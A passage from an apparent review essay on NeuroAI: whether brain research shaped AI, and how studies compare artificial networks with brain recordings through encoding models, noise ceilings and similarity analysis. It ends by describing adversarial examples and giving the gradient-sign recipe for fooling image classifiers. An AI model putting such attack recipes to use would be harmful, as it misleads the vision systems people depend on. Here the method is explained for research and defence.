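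The dopamine recordings came too late to inspire temporal-difference learning, and that order of events matters for NeuroAI. In 2023, Zador and colleagues wrote that insights into animal behaviour and neural activity "directly inspired" reinforcement learning. The 2026 roadmap more accurately says that Sutton and Barto "had independently formalized the same signal" that Schultz found. Even psychology's influence was less direct than it sounds. Sutton and Barto published models of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on much the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. In between, they had worked out the engineering problem of how a machine should learn from delayed rewards.

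The dopamine case is strong evidence that AI can help explain brains. It is weaker evidence that brain research improves AI, although an algorithm that evolution and engineers reached separately is probably a good one.

### Attention

Attention is the central operation of the transformer. For each word, the network scores how relevant the other available words are, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the information from those words. In "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", this lets the network use information about "trophy" when it processes "it".

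Neuroscientists also use the word "attention" for the way a brain gives some inputs priority over others. The April roadmap links the two kinds of attention through the principle that a system must allocate limited resources selectively. But attention does not save a standard transformer any computation. The transformer scores every available pair of words, including irrelevant ones, and this is one of its more computationally demanding steps. Fellous and colleagues, in the January report from the same workshop, call the transformer's version "rather abstract" while comparing it to the way context alters responses in the cortex. The 2023 paper's phrase, "loosely inspired", seems about right. That paper cites a 2010 network that combined separate glimpses of an image, as a moving eye does, so there was some contact between the fields, but this does not show that engineers needed the brain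 to invent the transformer.

### What drove the recent gains

How much credit neuroscience deserves for today's AI depends heavily on the transformer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, can see methods the company does not publish. There is public evidence about which algorithms mattered in earlier years.

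One estimate is that language models in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computation than those of 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

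They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7-fold. Because these gains multiply, the switch's share of the total is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72 per cent.

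That figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the transformer's share at about 20 per cent. Brains have many feedback connections, and an LSTM also feeds its own activity back into itself. The transformer dropped that loop, so on either estimate one of the largest measured gains in the field came from making networks less like the brain, which is awkward for NeuroAI. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each input and are a little closer to the brain's sparse activity, add about a factor of two in the same accounting.

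These studies cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and Kaplan describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Any gains from it build partly on the work of Thorndike and his successors, though not all reinforcement learning uses the temporal-difference error. The newest methods are mostly unpublished, so outsiders cannot trace their origins. Judging by the public evidence, recent progress has drawn on a few old ideas from neuroscience and very little from the past two decades of brain research.

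### Sutton's objection, and the birds

Sutton, whose work on animal learning is often listed among NeuroAI's successes, also wrote the best-known argument against designing AI around human minds. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods eventually beat those built on researchers' ideas of how minds work, because computing keeps getting cheaper. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

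Sutton's objection does not rule out learning from brains. He objects to building in knowledge, but he recommends search and learning, and studying brains might help improve both. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks kept convolution and certain kinds of invariance, though they discarded other built-in ideas about vision. His objection applies most to NeuroAI proposals that give a machine ready-made concepts. For example, Fellous and colleagues ask whether AI should begin with innate ideas of space, time and quantity, and Sutton lists space and objects among the things designers should leave out. The objection applies less to the April roadmap's plan to replace random starting weights, because that plan would use an evolutionary or developmental search to find better ones.

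Another difficulty is extracting a principle from a brain. Recordings show which cells fired and when, but not what the firing was for. Neuroscientists have often borrowed the explanation from other fields. They took models of efficient coding from information theory, models of memory from statistical mechanics, and an account of dopamine from reinforcement learning. The roadmap argues that connectomes and recordings from tens of thousands of neurons now make it possible to extract specific algorithms for the first time. Better data will help researchers choose between theories, but the historical record gives less reason to expect that the data will generate new ones.

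Zador and colleagues dispute the argument, made by some engineers, that AI no longer needs neuroscience because nobody studies birds to build better planes. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that some engineers still do. Their more important point is that the two fields have different goals. Aeronautical engineers want speed, range and cargo capacity rather than birdlike flight. If they wanted a machine that could fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch, they would do well to study birds closely. Zador and colleagues argue that AI researchers are trying to match a biological system, since their goal is human-level intelligence.

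That is a good answer for some of AI. Someone who wants a robot to move through a cluttered house as easily as a cat has a reason to study cats. But much of what people want from AI, such as a correct proof, working code or a safe taxi ride, doesn't depend on matching an animal's agility. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) made a related argument, that the space of possible designs is vast and the human brain is the only proof that human-level intelligence can exist. That was a strong reason to study brains in 2017, but engineers now also have working artificial systems to study and improve.

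### The limits named in 2023

The premise also depends on AI having limits, because engineers have little need for new ingredients if the existing ones suffice. In 2023, Zador and colleagues doubted language models' causal reasoning and physical common sense, and called AI systems brittle. A program that had mastered a video game could fail badly after a slight change to the rules or a few pixels, and a self-driving car might brake for an empty plastic bag.

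Since then AI has produced some of the most difficult abstract reasoning on record. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem in analysis. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof checker verified each result.

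A model's proof in number theory counts against the larger 2023 argument that abstract thought works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, though it doesn't test whether the model knows that a full glass will spill. Claude never had a body, so any such knowledge must have come from its training data, without anyone first building an artificial animal.

The researchers who proposed the NeuroAI agenda have also changed their views. In April 2026, Zador and colleagues called the best language models "impressively robust" within language, and they did not include causal reasoning among the three main gaps they listed. They now see brittleness mostly in machines that deal with the physical world.

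### Physical action and learning after deployment

The roadmap's heading for its first gap, "AI cannot interact with the physical world", is false as a general statement. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The roadmap's claim that self-driving systems still fail in unusual situations is better supported, and some of these failures are mistakes that few people would make. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though its cars kept running on city streets.

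Driving is also an unusually favourable case, because a car's main job is to avoid touching things. A household robot has to grip, lift, pour and wipe, with objects it has never handled. The roadmap's examples are clearing a dinner table and making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to the roadmap, the most capable robot in a typical home is still a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture. This is weak evidence about what laboratories can build, because what people own also depends on price and safety. Housework is still the roadmap's best example of something most people do easily and machines do not.

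As a biological remedy, it proposes designing the body and controller together. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and springy tendons store and release energy without instruction from the brain. Most robots are rigid, and separate teams often design their hardware and software. Engineers can test this specific suggestion, although it comes as much from anatomy as from neuroscience.

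The second gap is learning after deployment. Doctors keep learning from their patients, but a model's weights generally stay fixed once training ends. The roadmap gives the example of an image classifier that works at one hospital but does worse at another with different scanners, and cannot correct itself. Further training can adapt a model, but it tends to damage its performance on what it learned earlier. Brains seem to avoid this with two systems. The hippocampus stores individual episodes quickly, and replay during sleep gradually transfers them to the cortex, which learns more slowly.

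Developers work around the problem by giving models documents to search, tools to use, and context windows (the text a model can consult at once) that have grown from thousands of words or word fragments to millions. Zador and colleagues object that these methods "simulate memory without implementing learning". It is true that the model's weights don't change, but a user may not care where the information is stored. The gap matters most for skills that are hard to write down, such as recognizing a worn machine part by feel, and for systems that must adapt faster than their makers can retrain them. The events of 2026 have affected this gap less than the other two.

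### Energy and data

The third gap is efficiency. According to the roadmap, training one frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours by the age of thirty (20 watts × 263,000 hours). The training run uses about 9,500 times as much.

The ratio compares unlike things. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model usually starts from random weights. The ratio leaves out the energy used by all the animals that lived during that evolution. The roadmap's comparison of data, in which a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples and a language model needs most of the internet, has a similar problem. It leaves out the visual system the child inherited and the months the child has already spent looking at things.

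The energy comparison also changes because a company can train a model once and run it for all its users, while each human brain has to learn for itself. Divided among 9,500 users, the training energy is about 5.3 megawatt-hours per person, which is what a brain uses in thirty years. Divided among 100 million, it is 500 watt-hours per person, or what a brain uses in 25 hours. Running the model takes additional energy, whereas the brain's 5.3 megawatt-hours include thirty years of use.

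Computer hardware is still inefficient because it spends far more energy moving data between memory and processor than doing arithmetic. The roadmap attributes this to the von Neumann architecture, which keeps the two apart. In a brain, the synapses and neurons both store information and compute with it, and only about 0.1 per cent of neurons are active at any moment. Neuroscience therefore gives engineers a definite target for efficiency and some idea of how to reach it. However, the 2023 paper lists the von Neumann architecture among the things that AI owes to the study of the brain.

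## Comparison studies: do artificial networks and brains represent things alike?

Most comparisons of brains with AI are less tidy than the match between the dopamine recordings and the algorithm, where the theory predicted a single number for each moment. Researchers show the same images or sentences to an artificial network and to an animal or a person, record thousands of responses from each, and measure how closely the two sets correspond. These studies are the main evidence for the claim that artificial networks explain brains. Their results depend a good deal on how researchers measure the correspondence. Most use encoding models or representational similarity analysis.

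### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts recorded brain activity, in these studies from a network's activations. One widely used dataset comes from monkeys that looked at 2,560 images while 168 electrodes recorded from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that helps animals recognise objects. To compare a network with IT, researchers run the same images through the network and save the activations of one layer. For each electrode, they then find a set of weights that converts those activations into the recorded response:

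*ŷ*(*x*) = *W* · *z*(*x*) + *b*

Here *z*(*x*) is the list of activations that image *x* produces, and *ŷ*(*x*) is the predicted response. A layer can have far more activations than there are images, so countless choices of *W* would fit the recordings perfectly, noise included. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which discourages large weights by choosing *W* to minimise

Σ (*y*(*x*) − *ŷ*(*x*))² + *α*‖*W*‖²

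where *y*(*x*) is the recorded response, ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. They pick *α* by trying several values on part of the training data.

They then test the model on images not used in the fitting. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, fitted the weights on 90 per cent of the images, predicted the responses to the other 10 per cent, and correlated the predictions with the recordings. They did this ten times.

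The map is linear because a more flexible one, such as a second deep network, could learn to do the visual processing itself and might then predict IT well from raw pixels. A linear map can only reweight and add up what the layer already contains. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best one for each brain area, which gives a network extra chances to score well by luck. Gokce and Schrimpf chose layers using the same recordings they used for scoring, but they also checked the results against a private dataset, and the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly.

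### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. A model that has only the picture to go on cannot predict this variation, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on a given set of recordings. If the true responses to different images have a variance of *σ*ₛ², and the noise on each presentation has a variance of *σ*ₙ², averaging *n* presentations gives a ceiling of

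√(*σ*ₛ² / (*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ₙ²/*n*))

Suppose the noise variance is four times the signal variance. With one presentation of each stimulus, the noise ceiling is √(1/5), or 0.45. Averaging four presentations raises it to 0.71, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.89. Researchers divide a model's score by the ceiling, so a model that correlates at 0.6 with the four-presentation averages gets a normalised score of 0.85.

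Nobody knows the true variances, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the repeats. A common method is to split the presentations into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is *r*, the ceiling for the full average is √(2*r*/(1 + *r*)). In the example with four presentations, *r* would be 1/3, which again gives a ceiling of 0.71.

Estimates of the noise ceiling can be too low. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the common estimators mathematically and checked the results on simulated recordings. The estimators tend to underestimate the ceiling when the repeatable part of the response differs from one trial to the next, as it does when the "trials" are different people watching the same film. Researchers divide a model's raw score by the ceiling, so an underestimate inflates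 every model's score. Maier and colleagues think this may be why published models often beat the ceiling given by one popular estimator, which should be impossible. They recommend reporting a range when researchers have only a lower bound on the ceiling. A model with a raw score of 0.3 and an estimated ceiling of 0.4 would then score between 0.3 and 0.75.

### Representational similarity analysis

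Researchers use representational similarity analysis to test whether two systems represent the same pairs of inputs as alike or different. For each system, they calculate how much the responses to each pair of inputs differ, often as one minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. These numbers form a dissimilarity matrix. The researchers then correlate the entries of the two systems' matrices.

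With three inputs there are only three pairs to compare:

| Pair | Dissimilarity in the network | Dissimilarity in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is about 0.89, because both systems have one small value and two large ones. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. It is only 0.5 here, because the systems differ in which animal is less like a car. One researcher could report a close match and another a mediocre one from the same six numbers. The rank correlation is the more cautious choice when nobody knows how distances between patterns of brain activity should translate into distances between patterns of artificial units.

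A real study has many more pairs (100 images give 4,950), but the choice of measure still matters. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that models can rank differently depending on whether researchers use representational similarity or linear prediction.

The method requires no fitting and no matching of units to neurons, so it can compare electrode recordings with brain scans, or a monkey with a language model. However, it compares only the pattern of similarities, not what produces them. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every car on tarmac. A system that sorts the photographs by shape and one that sorts them by background will have similar matrices. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows this in simulations where systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways still get high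 similarity scores. It argues that current image sets probably contain such confounds.

### Networks that predict the visual cortex

AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom in computer vision, appeared in 2012. About a year later, as Linsley, Feng and Serre recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex did. A network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. Many researchers concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. Later work complicated that conclusion by showing that networks trained without object labels also predicted responses in the visual cortex well.

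The finding suggested that neuroscientists could get better models of the brain by waiting for better AI. To track this, researchers set up Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that tests any submitted model against dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour. The tests cover successive stages of the monkey visual system (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and the mistakes primates make in recognising objects.

At first, better networks scored higher. But on the IT data, Linsley and colleagues found that the trend reversed once networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. At that accuracy, the best-matching networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less. They found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of publicly available networks on other IT recordings. Of these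 networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer networks rely on different visual cues. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The match improved with network accuracy up to a point, then fell sharply as networks relied more on background textures and watermarks.

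Gokce and Schrimpf looked at the same question under more controlled conditions. They trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training images. Their fitted curves for the match with neurons (*S*ₙ) and with behaviour (*S*ᵦ) are:

*S*ₙ = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

*S*ᵦ = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

Here *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. On these curves, a network trained with 10¹⁹ operations scores 0.42 on neurons and 0.39 on behaviour. A hundred times more computation raises the neural score only to 0.45 but the behavioural score to 0.54. With enough computation, a network would make the same mistakes as a monkey, but its neural score would never exceed 0.48, so two systems can become more alike in behaviour without becoming much more alike internally.

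In November 2026 the same laboratory published a broader study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), which compared over 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Scores rose with training and then levelled off for every type of recording. Brain-inspired design helped mainly when training was short. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the visual system, scored well after very little training, but vision transformers overtook it when both were trained more.

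This study found that the match between networks and the brain leveled off as the networks became more accurate, though the more accurate ones still matched slightly better. Linsley and colleagues found that the match declined. The two groups used different networks and recordings, which may explain the difference. Both agree that making vision networks more accurate no longer makes them much better models of the visual cortex.

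The plateau may partly reflect the method, since fitting the linear map to more recordings raised the scores more than anything else Gokce and colleagues tried. The kind of map mattered too. They compared a separate linear map for each person or animal with a more flexible map that was partly shared between them:

| Recordings | Separate linear maps | Shared flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey, electrodes | 0.80 | 0.85 |
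| Human, fMRI (natural scenes) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Human, fMRI (objects) | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Human, magnetic fields (MEG) | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Human, scalp voltages (EEG), first set | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Human, scalp voltages (EEG), second set | 0.45 | 0.43 |

All these scores take the noise ceiling into account, yet they range from 0.25 to 0.85, so a claim such as "networks explain half of the visual cortex" means little unless the reader knows which recordings and map it is based on. Changing the map moved the monkey score by 0.05, whereas training a vision transformer partly on brain data raised its average score by only 0.006.

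### Language models and the brain

In the best-known study on language, published in 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people who read or listened to sentences. According to *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), the best model was GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain may itself be optimised for predicting the next word.

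Later studies found that the match continues to grow with scale, up to a point. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), alignment with brain signals rose with model size and with the amount of preceding text the model could use. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) applied representational similarity analysis to 23 models and also found that larger models trained on more text were more brain-like. But *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, are sufficient for predicting fMRI responses. Brain scans taken while people listen to stories may therefore not capture what larger models have gained in mathematics or programming.

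That would make sense if the scans mostly reflect the parts of language that small models already handle. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, 2025) concludes that the brain's language network corresponds best to formal competence, meaning command of a language's rules and patterns, and less well to the ability to use language for reasoning or dealing with the world.

AlKhamissi also finds that models can still improve on language benchmarks, which seems to conflict with a score of 100 per cent. One possible explanation is that the noise ceiling may have been underestimated. The 2021 study introduced an estimator that extrapolates from the available participants to an infinite number, and Maier and colleagues found that it tends to give values that are too low.

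The fit between language models and brain data is also weaker evidence than it first appears that the brain learns by predicting the next word. A model that learns to predict words has to learn about grammar, meaning and topic, which are useful for almost any other language task. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers this as an alternative explanation for the fit. On this view, the model and the brain both represent the riverside meaning of "bank", but the brain need not have learned it by predicting the next word.

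### Simple confounds

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study and found that much of the match had little to do with language. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one fMRI scan after each sentence. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so neighbouring scans look alike whatever the sentences mean. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. A model could then do well just by detecting that the sentences came from the same passage.

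To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no linguistic information, only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. On the shuffled data, it beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments, and it accounted for 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one and 63 per cent in the other. When the researchers kept each passage whole, the results for GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed, and the middle layers went from being the worst predictors of brain activity to the best.

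Keeping the passages whole removes this problem but leaves others. The 2021 study had found that even untrained language models, with random weights, predicted brain activity fairly well, which seemed to suggest that the transformer's design was itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced almost all of this to the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. They then added more complex features step by step to see how much of the trained model's success they could explain:

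| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Adding word meanings, ignoring context | 81% | 90% |
| Adding the sense of each word in context | 86% | 92% |
| Adding sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Results on the other two datasets were no better. For recordings from the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of GPT2-XL's success. For the third dataset, in which people listened to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. Hadidi, Feghhi and Song reached similar conclusions in Nature Communications in 2026 after testing a wide range of models and methods, though they added that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes. Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applied stricter controls to other datasets, and no result survived them. Some of its tests had few participants,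 so it adds only a little to the case.

Defenders have replied with their own controls. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations persist after researchers reduce the number of dimensions in the data, and that they appear only for models trained on human language. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) argues that neither next-word prediction nor information about individual words can fully explain the match. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) measured how much each earlier word contributed to a model's prediction of the next one. These contributions predicted fMRI activity beyond what sound and the rate of words could explain. Position in the text is harder to rule out as an explanation, because in the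 same study positional information dominated the final layer's contributions, which matched activity across much of the cortex.

The criticism also has limits. Sentence length is a confound, but word meaning is part of language, so a model that matches the brain's response to word meanings has matched part of its response to language. Feghhi and colleagues also note that they didn't analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features might matter more. Their results undermine the claim that the 2021 data showed a shared way of processing words in context, but better data might still show one.

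### The hypothesis that networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it depict the same scene, so a good image model and a good language model should both place that scene near other scenes of dogs and beaches. If the hypothesis is correct and also applies to brains, it would explain why networks built without any neuroscience predict brain activity at all.

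Huh and colleagues supported the hypothesis by showing that larger and more capable models had more similar representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that size alone can inflate similarity scores. Larger networks have more units, which makes chance similarities more likely. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between a layer in one network and a layer in the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

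Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's response to a dog might be paired with the other's response to a teapot. Repeating this many times shows how high the score can get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. For example, two networks might both place a dog nearest to a wolf and a fox, but the distance from dog to wolf might be twice as large in one network as in the other.

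Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They show that applying the correction to the best score across many layers can remove evidence of overall convergence, and they consider the question open. Agreement about neighbours is so far the better supported finding. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even a genuine correlation would not be enough to establish representation, because a pattern of activity represents something only if the rest of the system uses it in the right way.

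*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes how to extend the hypothesis to brains. If scale and capability push models towards an ideal representation, and brains share that representation, then whatever makes models agree with each other should also make them agree with brains. Results from vision do not fit this prediction well. Gokce and colleagues found that large networks of different designs reached similar scores, but the scores stopped rising with some variance still unexplained. Vision networks may be converging on something other than what the visual cortex does.

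### Grid cells and the choices behind a model

Some researchers look for a particular type of neuron instead of calculating an overall score. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires at a regular set of places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* reported that similar units appeared in networks trained to track their location. Nobody had built them in, which suggested that grid cells might be a natural solution to navigation.

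Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this interpretation in a 2022 paper, *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They argued that the grid cells depended on the modellers' choices and did not simply follow from training a network to navigate. If researchers adjust a model until the feature they are looking for appears, the result is weak evidence about why evolution produced that feature.

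Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units in several networks that navigated by vision and in others trained on non-spatial tasks. But the navigation networks produced them only "under a proper setting of training parameters", which is close to the critics' point. Finding grid-like units in non-spatial tasks also makes it harder to argue that grid cells are for navigation.

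Another defence is to judge models by how well they predict the activity of all the recorded cells, rather than by whether they contain grid cells. The entorhinal cortex has many other kinds of cell, and models that contain only grid cells predict its activity poorly, according to Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. The best network models predict the recorded cells as a whole almost as well as one animal's recordings predict another's. This test is better than looking for grid cells because a model cannot pass it by producing only one type of neuron. The test still cannot show which of the modeller's choices correspond to anything in the rat.

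### Prediction without shared mechanism

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object more generally that a network can predict the brain without working like the brain. They point out that networks that score highly on predicting the brain often fail to reproduce the results of psychological experiments on human vision. Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict the inferior temporal cortex (IT) disproportionately well because of how they process the backgrounds of images. Researchers had taken the match as evidence about object recognition.

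Feather and colleagues reply that this misunderstands IT, which carries information about many things besides an object's category, so a model that predicts IT's response to backgrounds is predicting something IT really does. This is a fair defence of the score, but it also implies that a high score does not show that the network and the monkey recognise objects in the same way.

One way to test how far prediction can be trusted is to use data generated by a known model. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial judgements, and checked whether that model predicted its own data better than the other 19 did. Sometimes another model predicted the data better. The flexible fitting that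 lets a model match human judgements also lets it match those of other models. This study used behavioural data, but encoding models rely on the same kind of linear fitting.

Researchers can also make the comparison more demanding. *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses the fact that each visual area resembles some other areas more than others, in a pattern that is very similar from person to person. If a network layer corresponds to V4, for example, it should resemble the other areas as V4 does. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models with nearly equal scores on a single area differed sharply. The result supports Bowers's suspicion that ordinary scores miss important differences, but it also shows that better measurements can detect them.

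### The NeuroAI Turing test

Feather and colleagues argue that researchers have been comparing models with the wrong standard, the noise ceiling, which shows how well a perfect model of one individual could do. Brains differ, so nobody expects one monkey's neurons to predict another's perfectly. A model passes their NeuroAI Turing test if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does, in both behaviour and internal activity. The embodied Turing test covers only behaviour.

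To run the test, researchers first choose a distance measure, which could come from an encoding model or representational similarity analysis. They calculate the distance between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The model passes if the two sets of distances do not differ significantly and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Both sets need correction for noise, because otherwise poor recordings would make everything look equally far apart.

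The change of standard can make the same networks look much closer to the brain. On the IT recordings used by Brain-Score, the best networks explain about half of the variance. According to Feather and colleagues, the similarity between networks and a monkey on the same data is about 90 per cent of the similarity between two monkeys. They report comparable figures for the mouse visual cortex and for human fMRI responses to natural images. Models do much worse on hearing, language, and an area of the monkey's frontal cortex recorded while the animal predicts how objects will move. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend less effort on the older vision datasets and collect harder ones.

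A model can also come close to this standard because the standard is low. Researchers can use thousands of a network's units to predict a monkey's neurons, but only the hundred or so neurons that the electrodes happened to reach in a second monkey. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between animals rises as researchers record from more neurons, and they extrapolate that it would approach 1 in the mouse visual cortex. A higher standard could reopen the gap between models and brains even if the models stayed the same.

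The test also needs enough animals. If the measure is symmetrical, three monkeys give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Six numbers can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a two-sided rank test cannot produce a *p*-value below 0.1. Every model would therefore pass that part of the test at the usual threshold of 0.05, and only the requirement that the model's distances not be systematically larger could rule out a poor one.

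Critics of benchmarks invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Feather and colleagues answer that scores on brain benchmarks have levelled off or fallen, which would be unlikely if researchers had learned to game them. They also let researchers choose the measure and encourage them to use several. This makes the test harder to exploit, but passing always depends on the measure and the data.

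### What similarity shows about mechanism

The network and the brain respond to the same images, so anything in the images that affects both will produce a correlation. A high encoding score shows that a linear map can predict the brain's responses from a layer's activations. But as Gokce and colleagues write, "improved predictivity alone does not establish mechanistic correspondence".

Low scores can be more informative than high ones. If something that IT clearly responds to can't be read out linearly from a network, the network is not a complete model of IT, whatever its mechanism. This conclusion still requires enough recordings to fit the linear map properly. Feather and colleagues regard comparison mainly as a way to rule models out, and on that view the practical problem is that it currently rules out too few.

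Researchers can rule out more of the possible explanations for a match between a network and a brain by choosing the inputs deliberately. For example, photographs of cows on beaches separate shape from background better than ordinary photographs do. Some laboratories use a network to design images that should drive a particular neuron as strongly as possible, then show those images to the animal. If the neuron responds as predicted, that is better evidence for the model than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, because the model has to be right about images for which nobody had recorded responses. This evidence is still only about the relation between the image and the response.

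How much this matters depends on what the model is for. *Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes between a model used as a tool and one meant to describe how the visual cortex computes. An engineer designing a visual prosthesis might need only accurate predictions of how neurons will respond. A neuroscientist who wants to know how the inferior temporal (IT) cortex recognises a face would also need experiments that intervene in the brain.

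## Building experiments: does brain data or brain structure improve AI?

To test whether the brain can help engineers improve AI, researchers have to change a network using a measurement from a brain and see what improves, because comparing a finished network with a brain cannot show this. Most experiments of this kind concern vision, particularly one weakness that artificial networks have and people mostly do not.

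### Adversarial examples

Mineault and colleagues illustrate the weakness in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* with a photograph of a chihuahua. After a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice, a standard image classifier confidently labels the dog a microwave. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. The simplest recipe for making one reuses the calculus of training. Instead of adjusting the weights to lower the loss *L*, an attacker works out how the loss depends on each pixel and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

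*x*(attack) = *x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

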